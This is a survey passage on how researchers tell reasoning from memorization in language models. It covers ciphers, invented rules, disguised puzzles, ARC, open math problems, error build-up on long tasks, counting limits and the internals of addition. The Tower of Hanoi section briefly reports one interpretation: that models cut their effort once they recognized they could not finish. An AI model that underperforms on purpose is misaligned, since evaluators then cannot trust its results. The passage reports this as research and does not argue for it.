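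They tested GPT-4o in December 2024, along with several open models that failed almost entirely. GPT-4o decoded every message made of ordinary words at a shift of 3 but only 68% at a shift of 9. When it had to encode ordinary words, it got 64% right at a shift of 3 and none at 6 or 9. A shift of 3 is especially common in writing about ciphers, so these results repeat the frequency effect that McCoy and colleagues found. Even an unlimited supply of new messages doesn't rule out memorization, because there are only 25 shifts, and a table covering all of them would have just 650 pairs of letters. Musawi and Lu require that contamination give a model no advantage on such a test, but GPT-4o's higher scores at a shift of 3 suggest that it did.

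They also told GPT-4o to write out the table of letters before its answer. Every usable table was correct, but on ordinary words it then got only 10% of the answers right at a shift of 6 and 2% at a shift of 9. It evidently had the rule but failed to apply it letter by letter. GPT-4o is long out of date, and o1-preview already handled common and rare shifts about equally well on most messages.

### Invented rules

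A generated test can also use rules that contradict common sense. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, built a test called RuleWorld from 4.94 million such rules. One rule is that anyone who is happy goes to the forest, and another is that anyone who enters a forest catches fire. Together they imply that a happy person will catch fire. A model that relied on general knowledge would probably give the wrong answer if asked what happens to a happy person.

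Yu and colleagues put 1,000 rules in the prompt and asked three kinds of question. The table gives the accuracy of two models from 2026 when the rules were in ordinary English.

| Model | One rule | Several separate rules | A chain of two to four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0% | 91.1% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 86.0% | 64.3% |

The chains required the models to find the right rules among hundreds of irrelevant ones as well as reason from strange premises, so either difficulty could explain the low scores. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues tested three other models, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, with and without the irrelevant rules. These models averaged between 51% and 68% with 1,000 rules in the prompt, and scored between 74% and 90% with only the necessary rules. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the rules, and the models could usually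 apply a nonsensical rule once they had it.

Researchers would have to ask the same questions with believable rules to find out whether the strangeness itself lowers performance. Invented content also does not entirely remove task contamination, because the training text is full of statements of the form "if this, then that", even though little has been written about happiness leading to forest fires.

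### Languages in disguise

Obfuscation replaces the meaningful words or symbols in a problem with meaningless or misleading ones but keeps the problem's structure. Researchers can then compare results on the disguised problem with results on the original, a comparison that RuleWorld lacks.

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) disguises 82 problems from the United Kingdom's Linguistics Olympiad by changing the letters in words. GPT-5 can already translate Welsh, so it doesn't need to work out Welsh grammar from the examples in a problem. Its knowledge of Welsh is not much use once the letters of the Welsh words have changed.

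Swapping letters at random would make many of the problems unsolvable. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" depends on the last vowel of the word: *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* or *ı*. A solver has to notice these four pairs of vowels, so a disguise can swap one pair for another but must keep each pair together. Khouja and colleagues wrote such rules by hand for every problem, then produced up to six disguised versions of each.

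In the March 2026 version of the study, the best models scored about 59% on the original problems, while the top score on the disguised ones was 48%, by GPT-5. Disguise also lowered accuracy on 2025 contest problems that had not yet been published, so copies of the questions in the training data cannot be the only cause of the drop, and knowledge of the languages must have contributed.

A more direct check removed the information needed to solve the problems. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, but only 2% of the disguised ones. In one case, it simply translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. Since knowledge and guessing contribute so little on the disguised problems, most of GPT-5's 48% must come from working with the examples. Its accuracy fell from 81% on the easiest level to less than 31% on the hardest.

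Not all of the 11-point drop reflects lost knowledge. In a randomized trial with 172 people, scores were 5.7% lower on disguised problems than on the originals, probably because the spellings looked strange. The trial used six fairly easy problems, so the figure may not apply to the whole test. But unfamiliar strings of letters could well make the task harder for models too.

### Plans and games under new names

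Mystery Blocksworld is an obfuscated version of Blocksworld, a planning test in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by picking them up and putting them down. The rules are the same, but the actions have names such as "attack" and "feast". Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary problems, 52.8% of mystery problems and 37.3% of problems in which random strings replaced the names. Newer models seem to depend less on the names. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that obfuscating a range of planning problems still lowered the scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, but less severely than in earlier research.

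The most detailed comparison of different disguises is in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026). In general game playing, programs receive the rules of a game in a formal language and have to play it without any other preparation. The paper uses 35 game descriptions from public collections, including versions of chess, checkers and Pac-Man. A description represents each state of the game as a list of facts, such as which piece is on which square, and its rules determine which facts hold after a move. For example, one rule makes a square blank when a player moves a piece away from it. Any fact that no rule produces is false.

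The researchers asked four models to work out the next state, list the legal moves, work out the state after five given moves, or choose five legal moves and give the resulting state. A simulator supplied the correct answers. The descriptions are public, and a name like "rook" would let a model rely on its knowledge of chess, so the researchers repeated the five-move task with new names. They kept the language's keywords and replaced everything else in three ways. For instance, "cell" became "term12" (a placeholder), "openvessel" (dictionary words) or "AoinIj6" (a random string). The table gives the share of answers that were exactly right.

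| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B | Meta's Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| Legal moves | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| Five moves chosen by the model | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |
| **Five given moves, original names** | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Five given moves, random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
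| Five given moves, placeholders | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Five given moves, dictionary words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues describe the drop in performance from obfuscation as mild. This is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro if partly correct answers count. The average overlap between the facts it gave and the correct facts was 0.87 with the original names and between 0.82 and 0.90 with the new names. By the stricter measure, Gemini lost between 9 and 21 percentage points, and GPT-OSS 120B lost most of its accuracy.

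A five-move score, however, exaggerates how much placeholders reduce accuracy on each move. If a model has the same chance of getting each move right, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 73.4% with the original names implies about 94% accuracy per move, and its 58.3% with placeholders implies about 90%. Consistent with this, the gap between original names and placeholders was 9 points after one move and 18 points after ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro could evidently follow the rules of a game whose names meant nothing, but it made mistakes somewhat more often.

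The three disguises did different amounts of harm, which suggests that priors affect the answers in some way beyond the help that meaningful names give. If losing that help were the only effect, all three disguises would do equal harm. Dictionary words lowered exact-answer accuracy the most in every model. Random strings lowered it the least in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and were within two points of placeholders in the other two. When partly correct answers counted, random strings did the least harm in all four models.

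Priors seem to both help and hurt. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9 points higher with the original names than with random strings, so familiar names helped. It scored 12 points lower with dictionary words than with random strings, apparently because the words' irrelevant meanings interfered. A procedure that used only the form of the rules would score the same with all three kinds of names.

Świechowski and colleagues think that the dictionary words confused the models because their meanings conflicted with the rules. The evidence for this is limited, because they chose neutral words for things like weather, tools and landforms rather than misleading ones. Calling a rook a bishop would be a much stronger test. The names might also have been hard to tell apart. The researchers suggest this about placeholders such as "term12" and "term13", and it could also apply to invented compounds like "openvessel".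 The order was also different for o1-preview, which did worst with random strings. One possible reason is contamination, since Mystery Blocksworld had been public since 2022 and o1-preview may have seen its obfuscated vocabulary in training.

An unplanned conflict item gave stronger evidence of a prior. The description of a game called *farmers* lacked two rules that common sense would lead a player to expect, under which someone who buys or grows an item loses any goods of a different type. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it pointed out the omission. But when the Gemini models had to work out the next state, they followed common sense and applied the missing rules anyway.

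Some of the other errors did not come from priors. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly listed the right facts but put the brackets in the wrong places, which made the whole answer count as wrong.

### Solving a new puzzle with the wrong rule

A model may solve a new problem by a different method from the one the test was meant to measure. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of colored-grid puzzles. A solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set of 480 such puzzles, each built around an idea such as "inside and outside".

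In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule behind each puzzle as well as produce the grid. The models received the grids as text, with a number for each color. With Python available, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, while people who saw them as pictures solved 73%. But the stated rule was wrong or missed the intended idea for about 27% of o3's correct grids, about 27% of Gemini's, 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's.

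In one puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a row. Each color is represented by a number, and Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the correct grid, but renumbering the colors could change its answer to the same puzzle.

Claude did not recall this answer, and its rule requires some calculation. But the rule is a heuristic that happens to work on the grids it was given, not a general method for finding the middle color. Solving a new puzzle can show that a model did not memorize the solution, but not that its rule works for every grid of that kind.

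The stated rules agreed with the grids in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, but they are not a direct record of how the models worked, because a model could produce a grid in one way and describe it in another. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people had no color numbers to distract them and about 19% of their rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. The problem was reversed when the models worked from pictures. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%, so it often identified the rule but failed to apply it.

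One way to check whether a model has found a puzzle's general rule is to test it on more grids that follow the same rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège et al., 2026) introduces 1,600 new generated puzzles with ten test grids each. Eight open reasoning models averaged 31% on them and 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023. Part of that difference may be due to models having seen the original puzzles in training, but some of the new puzzles may also be harder. In the counting puzzles, for example, the answer appears in a less familiar form.

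The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved all ten grids in 23% of the puzzles, some but not all in 70%, and none in 7%. If it had either found the rule and applied it perfectly or failed to find it, it would have solved all ten in about 63% of the puzzles and none in the rest. Chance alone doesn't explain the results either, because a model with a 63.5% chance on every grid would solve all ten only about 1% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B had apparently mastered some rules, but on most puzzles it found only part of the rule or made mistakes in applying it. In 69% of the puzzles, at least one of the eight models solved all ten grids, so unsolvable grids can't account for most of the failures.

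Another approach is to have a model use the same rule in different ways. In *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), the model writes a program that carries out the rule, judges whether five other examples follow it, makes up an example, repairs a faulty one, and works backward from a finished grid. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 solved 63% to 89% of ARC's public training puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five tasks on 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

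Much of this decline comes from requiring success on every task. Someone who passes each of five independent tasks 60% of the time will pass all five about 8% of the time. The tasks also differed in strictness. For the public puzzles, a program had to work on hundreds of grids, while working backward required only one correct answer. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and an example that the researchers counted as faulty might fit another reasonable rule. Still, the models failed some tasks on puzzles for which they had written a correct program. They could state the rule exactly but did not always follow it, much as GPT-4o wrote correct cipher tables and then made mistakes in decoding.

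### Problems nobody had solved

An open research problem has no known answer to memorize. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that the model needed only one attempt. OpenAI has published a summary of the model's chain of thought, which two experts rewrote with the help of another OpenAI model, but it has not published the original text.

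OpenAI followed this in October with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project noted in November that about 45% of the 722 came with proof code that a computer can check.

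A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, also came out that month. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after several independent checks.

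These results rule out recall of a finished answer, at least for the famous problems. For some of the less prominent of the 372 problems, specialists may have overlooked a paper that already contained a solution. The results also make it hard to argue that language models can only repeat solutions from their training text. But they do not show how the models found the proofs, because a proof's correctness does not depend on how it was found.

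The distinction between an algorithm and a prior also works differently here than in arithmetic. A single algorithm can add any pair of numbers, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable. Mathematicians therefore need a learned sense of which approaches are promising, which is a prior. Relying on it need not lead to false conclusions if something else checks each step.

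If Claude could run Lean while it worked on the Riemann hypothesis, it could have tried steps until Lean accepted them, so the proof's reliability would not show that Claude itself reasons reliably. Alpöge also guided the approach, although he says Claude outpaced him near the end. The unit distance result is more informative about a model working alone. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model reasoned as a human would, and that humans do not use Lean when they reason.

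In Subbarao Kambhampati's rival account, approximate retrieval, a model only needs to have seen enough written steps to combine them into a plausible solution, which someone can then verify. The October results, in which the model made no reported progress on roughly nine in ten problems, could help test this. If Kambhampati is right, the problems it solved should depend on techniques common in its training text more often than equally difficult problems it failed to solve.

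## Longer problems and the limits of step-by-step execution

Researchers can also make a problem longer without changing its rules and see how accuracy changes. An algorithm should work at any length, but occasional mistakes add up over more steps, so we first need to know how much they alone would lower accuracy.

### What occasional slips would do

In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk cannot sit on a smaller one. To move ten disks, the solver moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, then moves the nine on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *d* disks require 2^*d* − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks.

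Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *p*, makes its errors independently and never corrects them. Its chance of getting *n* moves right in a row is *p*^*n*. With *p* = 0.999, it solves the ten-disk puzzle about 36% of the time, and with *p* = 0.9999, about 90%.

| Disks | Moves | Solved if *p* = 0.999 | Solved if *p* = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 95% |
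| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% | 81% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |

Plotted against the number of disks, the fall from 60% to 2% would look like a collapse, even though the model is just as reliable on every move. Plotted against the number of moves, the decline is gradual. At any constant *p*, the number of steps must grow by a factor of ln 0.2 / ln 0.8 ≈ 7.2 for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%. If accuracy falls that far over a much smaller increase, individual steps must be getting less reliable as the task grows.

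A decline in accuracy on longer problems is not, on its own, evidence that a model lacks an algorithm. Even a collapse can happen because a longer problem gives the model more to keep track of or requires more text than its output limit allows.

Small gains in per-step accuracy also greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the number of steps *n* at which the chance of success drops to *s*, which gives *n* = ln *s* / ln *p*. A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With 99.9% of steps right, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps.

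### Long multiplication

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that the models of the time did much worse at multiplication as the numbers got longer. They proposed that the models match parts of a calculation with parts seen in training. To multiply 49 by 7, for example, a solver multiplies 9 by 7 to get 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then multiplies 4 by 7 to get 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, which gives 343. A model might have learned each of these steps from other problems and join them without having a general procedure. A longer multiplication has more steps, so it is more likely to include one the model hasn't learned.

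Slips would also cause a steep decline. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes *n*² one-digit products, so doubling the length quadruples the products. If slips in these products were the only errors, a model that got 80% of three-digit problems right would get only about 41% of six-digit problems right (0.8⁴). Evidence for matching therefore has to come from something other than the decline, such as better results on problems whose parts appeared in training.

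Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, dispute a broader conclusion from *Faith and Fate*, that language models lack the capacity to chain simple operations together. They suggest instead that small inaccuracies in how a network picks out the relevant earlier text add up over a long problem until they tip it into a wrong answer. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions *q* in which errors can point. When *q* is 2, accuracy on a problem of length *c* is

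1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

This curve stays near 100% for short problems, then falls from 80% to 20% as the length grows by a factor of about 2.7, much faster than it would if errors were independent. In tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight tasks, the formula fitted much better than *p*^*n*, although it failed completely in one example. One task was to start with a small number and repeatedly multiply it by a second number and add a third, which is the kind of chaining in dispute.

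So noise in a correct procedure can produce a fairly rapid decline. But the fit does not prove that the models follow a correct procedure, because many smooth curves resemble each other. Raju and Netrapalli also found some evidence that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic.

### Puzzles that models stop solving

The best-known claim of a collapse comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested reasoning models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles, with 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. These three models are now old.

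| Puzzle | Task | Approximate size at which accuracy neared zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers by sliding and jumping forward | 4 of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor near a rival agent unprotected | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
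| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 30 blocks |

Slips can explain some of this. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, but its accuracy collapsed at nine disks. Nine disks take twice as many moves as eight, so slips alone would lower its accuracy to about 3%, or less than one expected success in 25 attempts.

However, a fixed error rate per move does not explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. It was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If that means it solved 95% of those puzzles, it made about one error in 600 moves and should have solved about two thirds of the eight-disk puzzles, but it solved almost none. Its first error also came before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten. At a fixed error rate, adding disks would not make the first error come earlier. Either each move was harder with more disks, or the model approached larger puzzles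 differently.

The models also wrote less reasoning as they neared the point of collapse, although they had room for more. Slips in individual steps would not cause this drop. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) mentions the interpretation that the models recognized they could not finish and reduced their effort.

Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the models had trouble carrying out the method rather than finding it. The Checker Jumping result is less informative because the algorithm in that prompt tries possible moves and backtracks when they fail, so the models still had to search for the solution.

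It is also unclear why models that could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi failed at an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would make this a frequency effect. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because a simple rule gives each move in the Tower of Hanoi while other puzzles require a search among alternatives. Shojaee and colleagues reply that an 11-move puzzle leaves little to search. Comparing common and rare puzzles that need equally large searches would help show whether rarity or search explains the failure.

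### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

Some critics argued that the models failed simply because they reached the length limit of 64,000 word fragments. The prompt asked for the full list of moves both during the reasoning and in the answer. If a move takes about ten fragments, a twelve-disk puzzle needs about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. But an eight-disk puzzle needs only about 5,000, so the limit cannot explain failures at that size. The revised paper omits puzzles with more than twelve disks.

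Critics also pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross the river in a boat that holds three people, so the models were failing at impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases from the revised paper as well. The failures with three pairs remain, because that puzzle has a solution.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* asked models for a program instead of a list of moves. In preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote, with high accuracy, a short program that prints all 32,767 moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. The models could evidently state the algorithm, but they may have recalled it, because the program is a standard programming exercise. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools partly for this reason.

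A model that can write and run a program doesn't have to execute the steps itself, and a computer makes practically no errors in executing them. This removes the length limit in practice whenever the model can state the procedure exactly. The test then measures whether the model can find and write an algorithm, rather than whether it can carry one out. Unfamiliar puzzles test that ability better than the Tower of Hanoi does.

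### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made at least one mistake more than half the time.

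The models also became less accurate per turn as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced earlier answers in the conversation with correct or incorrect ones. The more incorrect answers the conversation contained, the more often the models were wrong at turn 100. This looks like the influence of a prior, because another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a series of wrong answers. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not.

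Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. At 80% accuracy or better, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while DeepSeek-V3 could add at most six when it answered directly. By the slip formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps. If it were as reliable on the Tower of Hanoi, it would solve about 90% of ten-disk puzzles, but a sum is easier in one respect because the model can add the numbers in any order.

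Another way to prevent errors from spreading is to give the model one step at a time. *LEAD* (2026) describes this method as showing the model only the current position and having it return one move and the next position. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) combines this method with voting and accepts a move once it has *k* more votes than any other. The system made no errors in solving a task of over a million steps, about as many as a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi requires.

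Voting can greatly reduce errors. Suppose a model is right 999 times in 1,000, its errors are independent, and all its wrong votes go to the same move. If a move needs a three-vote lead to win, the chance that the wrong move wins is about (0.001/0.999)³, or one in a billion. Over a million moves, the chance of any error is about 0.1%. Voting would not help in positions where the model consistently chose the wrong move, so the flawless run suggests that its errors were mostly irregular. But the surrounding program divided up the work, so the result does not show that a model could do all of it alone.

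OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that models "starting with GPT-5.5" no longer have the problem Apple found, but he gave no measurements. He said it would be interesting to revisit the results. Under Kambhampati's approximate-retrieval account, newer models can follow more steps because they have learned from more examples. If he is right, accuracy should drop where examples become scarce. If the models have instead become better at executing an algorithm, their error rate per step should have fallen at every problem size.

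### Counting identical symbols

Counting is about the simplest procedure that works at any length. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) introduced Stable Counting Capacity, a measure of how far a model can count before it fails. Dai and Fan disabled tools, gave 126 model variants sequences like "a, a, a, a", and asked how many letters there were. They kept lengthening the sequences while the average error stayed below 5%.

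Every model failed on inputs far shorter than the maximum it could accept. Past the point of failure, the answers often jumped to round numbers such as 500. Dai and Fan concluded that models move through a finite number of count-like internal states, much as a child counts on fingers, rather than applying a counting rule, and that they guess once the states run out.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, later extended the study to 205 models and required exact answers. They defined a model's capacity as the length that best separates mostly right answers from mostly wrong ones. The median capacity was 50, and Claude Opus 4 had the highest, at 627. Some newer models had lower capacities than older ones. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, below Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5.5 reached about 100, compared with about 200 for GPT-5.4. The median rose only from 35 for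 models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026.

These results allow a direct test of the slip formula. For several models, Dai and Fan repeated the measurement near the limit and found where accuracy fell below 80% and where it reached 20%. The last column shows where accuracy would reach 20% if each extra letter added the same small risk of error.

| Model | Last length with at least 80% accuracy | First length with at most 20% accuracy | Slip formula's prediction for 20% |
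|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 313 | 345 | 2,260 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 347 | 391 | 2,500 |
| GPT-5.4 | 205 | 216 | 1,480 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93 | 134 | 670 |

Independent slips cannot explain this fall. Raju and Netrapalli's formula cannot easily explain it either, because a fall over a 10% increase in length would require well over 100 error directions, and they found only a few in their own tasks. The models did make isolated slips at shorter lengths, but something else causes the fall at the limit.

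That something need not be a shortage of states. Three of Dai and Fan's later findings count against the comparison with fingers, at least in its simplest form:

- The limit depends on the format. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. A single stock of states would run out at the same number, so the model would need a separate stock for each format.
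- Some information about the count survives. In five of six open models, an estimate of the count read from an early layer kept rising beyond the limit, at 30% to 50% of its earlier rate. In the last layer, the estimate fell as the true count rose.
- Gemini 3.7 Flash often gave a total exactly 100 too low. When the researchers asked only for the last digit, it was right 233 times out of 240, on sequences of up to 479 letters. It had apparently kept track of the units and lost a hundred. Since this model reasons before it answers, it may have made the mistake in its written reasoning.

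The collapse is therefore good evidence that counting breaks down at a characteristic length, but not that the model has used up a fixed set of states.

A model's counting limit is not evidence of a general inability to follow rules over many steps. Dai and Fan also had models follow chains of links between words, update a running total, and track a simple machine as it changed between four states. Claude Sonnet 5, with a counting limit of 89, followed chains of about 300 links. GPT-5.6 Terra, with a limit of about 115, tracked the machine through 320 changes with 97% accuracy, and its accuracy did not collapse on any of these tasks within the range tested. These results are consistent with Bubeck's claim, although the tasks are not Apple's puzzles.

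The researchers attribute the difference to landmarks in the text. A model following a chain can write down the word it has reached and find that word again. If it writes "40" while counting identical letters, nothing in the text shows which letter was the fortieth. This would explain why reasoning helped so little. In 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as much text.

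Priors seem to fill the gap. Of the 697 incorrect chains of thought that Dai and Fan classified, 125 numbered the letters one by one but stopped at a round total, and another 96 ran on past the true end. (Whether such written steps determine the answer is a separate question.)

People who know how to count and add also lose count and make mistakes in long calculations. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) cites research showing that children first learn to count up to about five, then generalize to all whole numbers. Children show that they grasp the rule by applying it to unfamiliar numbers, even if they can't count thousands of objects without a mistake.

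Dai and Fan say that a person with a pencil has no limit on this task, but they did not test anyone. Crossing out each letter with a pencil provides the landmark that the models lacked. A person who had to count 300 identical letters without pointing or marking might also fail, so a fair comparison would either take the pencil away or let the model run a program, which can keep its place and count any number of letters.

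## How language models add numbers internally

Accuracy on longer problems can show where a model's method fails, but not what the method is. To find that out, researchers examine the network's internals while it solves a problem. Addition suits this kind of study because answers are easy to check and the problems are practically unlimited.

### Layers, neurons and interventions

Language models process text as a series of tokens, such as words, word fragments and numbers. In Llama 3 8B, every whole number below 1,000 is a single token, so "226 − 68 =" has four tokens. The model's internal state at each token is a list of 4,096 numbers, which each of its 32 layers updates in turn.

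Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one token's list to another's, and thousands of neurons, which work on each token's list separately. A neuron calculates a single number, called its activation, from the list. It then multiplies a fixed pattern of changes by the activation and adds the result to the list. After the last layer, the model uses the list for "=" to predict the answer.

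The simplest form of ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero. Zero may be an unusual value for that neuron, so researchers often use its average activation over many problems instead. If accuracy then falls, the neuron was contributing to the answers. The neuron may still matter if accuracy stays the same, because other neurons can make up for its loss.

Activation patching needs two problems. Nikankin and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on problems such as 21 + 17 and saved the activations. They then ran it on 226 − 68, but replaced the output of one component with the saved value. If the component matters, 158 should become less likely and 38 more likely. They measured the effect as

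½ × [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)]

where P is the probability the model normally gives an answer and P\* is the probability after patching.

Interventions like these are better evidence than patterns in the activations alone. A researcher may be able to read a sum from the network's state even though later layers never use it. If changing that part of the state changes the answer as predicted, the network probably uses it.

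### Small networks that add around a circle

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a very small network, trained only on modular addition, got its answers. Modular addition keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

The network places each number at an angle on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, nine o'clock is at 270° and five o'clock is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or two o'clock. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle rather than the angle itself, so to add two angles *x* and *y* it uses the identities

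cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 270° and 150°, these give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. Sums past twelve need no special treatment, because a full turn returns to the same point on the circle.

Nanda's network added numbers modulo 113, so neighbouring numbers on a single circle would be only about 3° apart and easy to confuse. The network used several circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers, so that numbers close together on one circle were far apart on another.

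Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named this method the "clock" algorithm, and found that some small networks use a variant they called "pizza", which starts from the point halfway between the two numbers. The point halfway between nine o'clock and five o'clock lies in the direction of seven o'clock, or 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is again two o'clock. If the two numbers are opposite each other, the halfway point is the centre of the circle and has no direction, so the network has to rely on its other circles.

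Later research supports this picture of small networks. A Fourier feature is a part of the internal state that rises and falls with a fixed period as a number increases, like a sine or cosine. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), small networks maintained their accuracy on modular addition when the researchers kept only the average and five Fourier components of the neurons' activations, and did not do well without those components. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that products such as cos *x* sin *y* became dominant in the middle of a small image-generating network, as we would expect if it used the identities.

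Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, inserted modular addition problems into the ordinary training text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. A hundred arbitrary tokens stood for the numbers, and half of the 10,000 possible sums never appeared in training. Models learned to solve the missing sums only if they were larger and saw the task often, and those that did well had more of the relevant Fourier features. A language model can therefore learn a general method of modular addition from examples mixed into ordinary text, but the experiment does not show how models do ordinary sums.

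### Heuristics for 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues first patched whole components of Llama 3 8B. A few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the final token, where neurons in the middle and later layers produced the answer. A simple classifier could accurately read the answer from the final token's state only at about layer 16 and later.

Researchers call the set of components that mattered for arithmetic a circuit. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the model kept 96% of its performance on the four basic operations. They measured performance by how strongly the model favoured the correct answer on problems it normally gets right, not by accuracy.

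In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high performance. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important for that operation alone.

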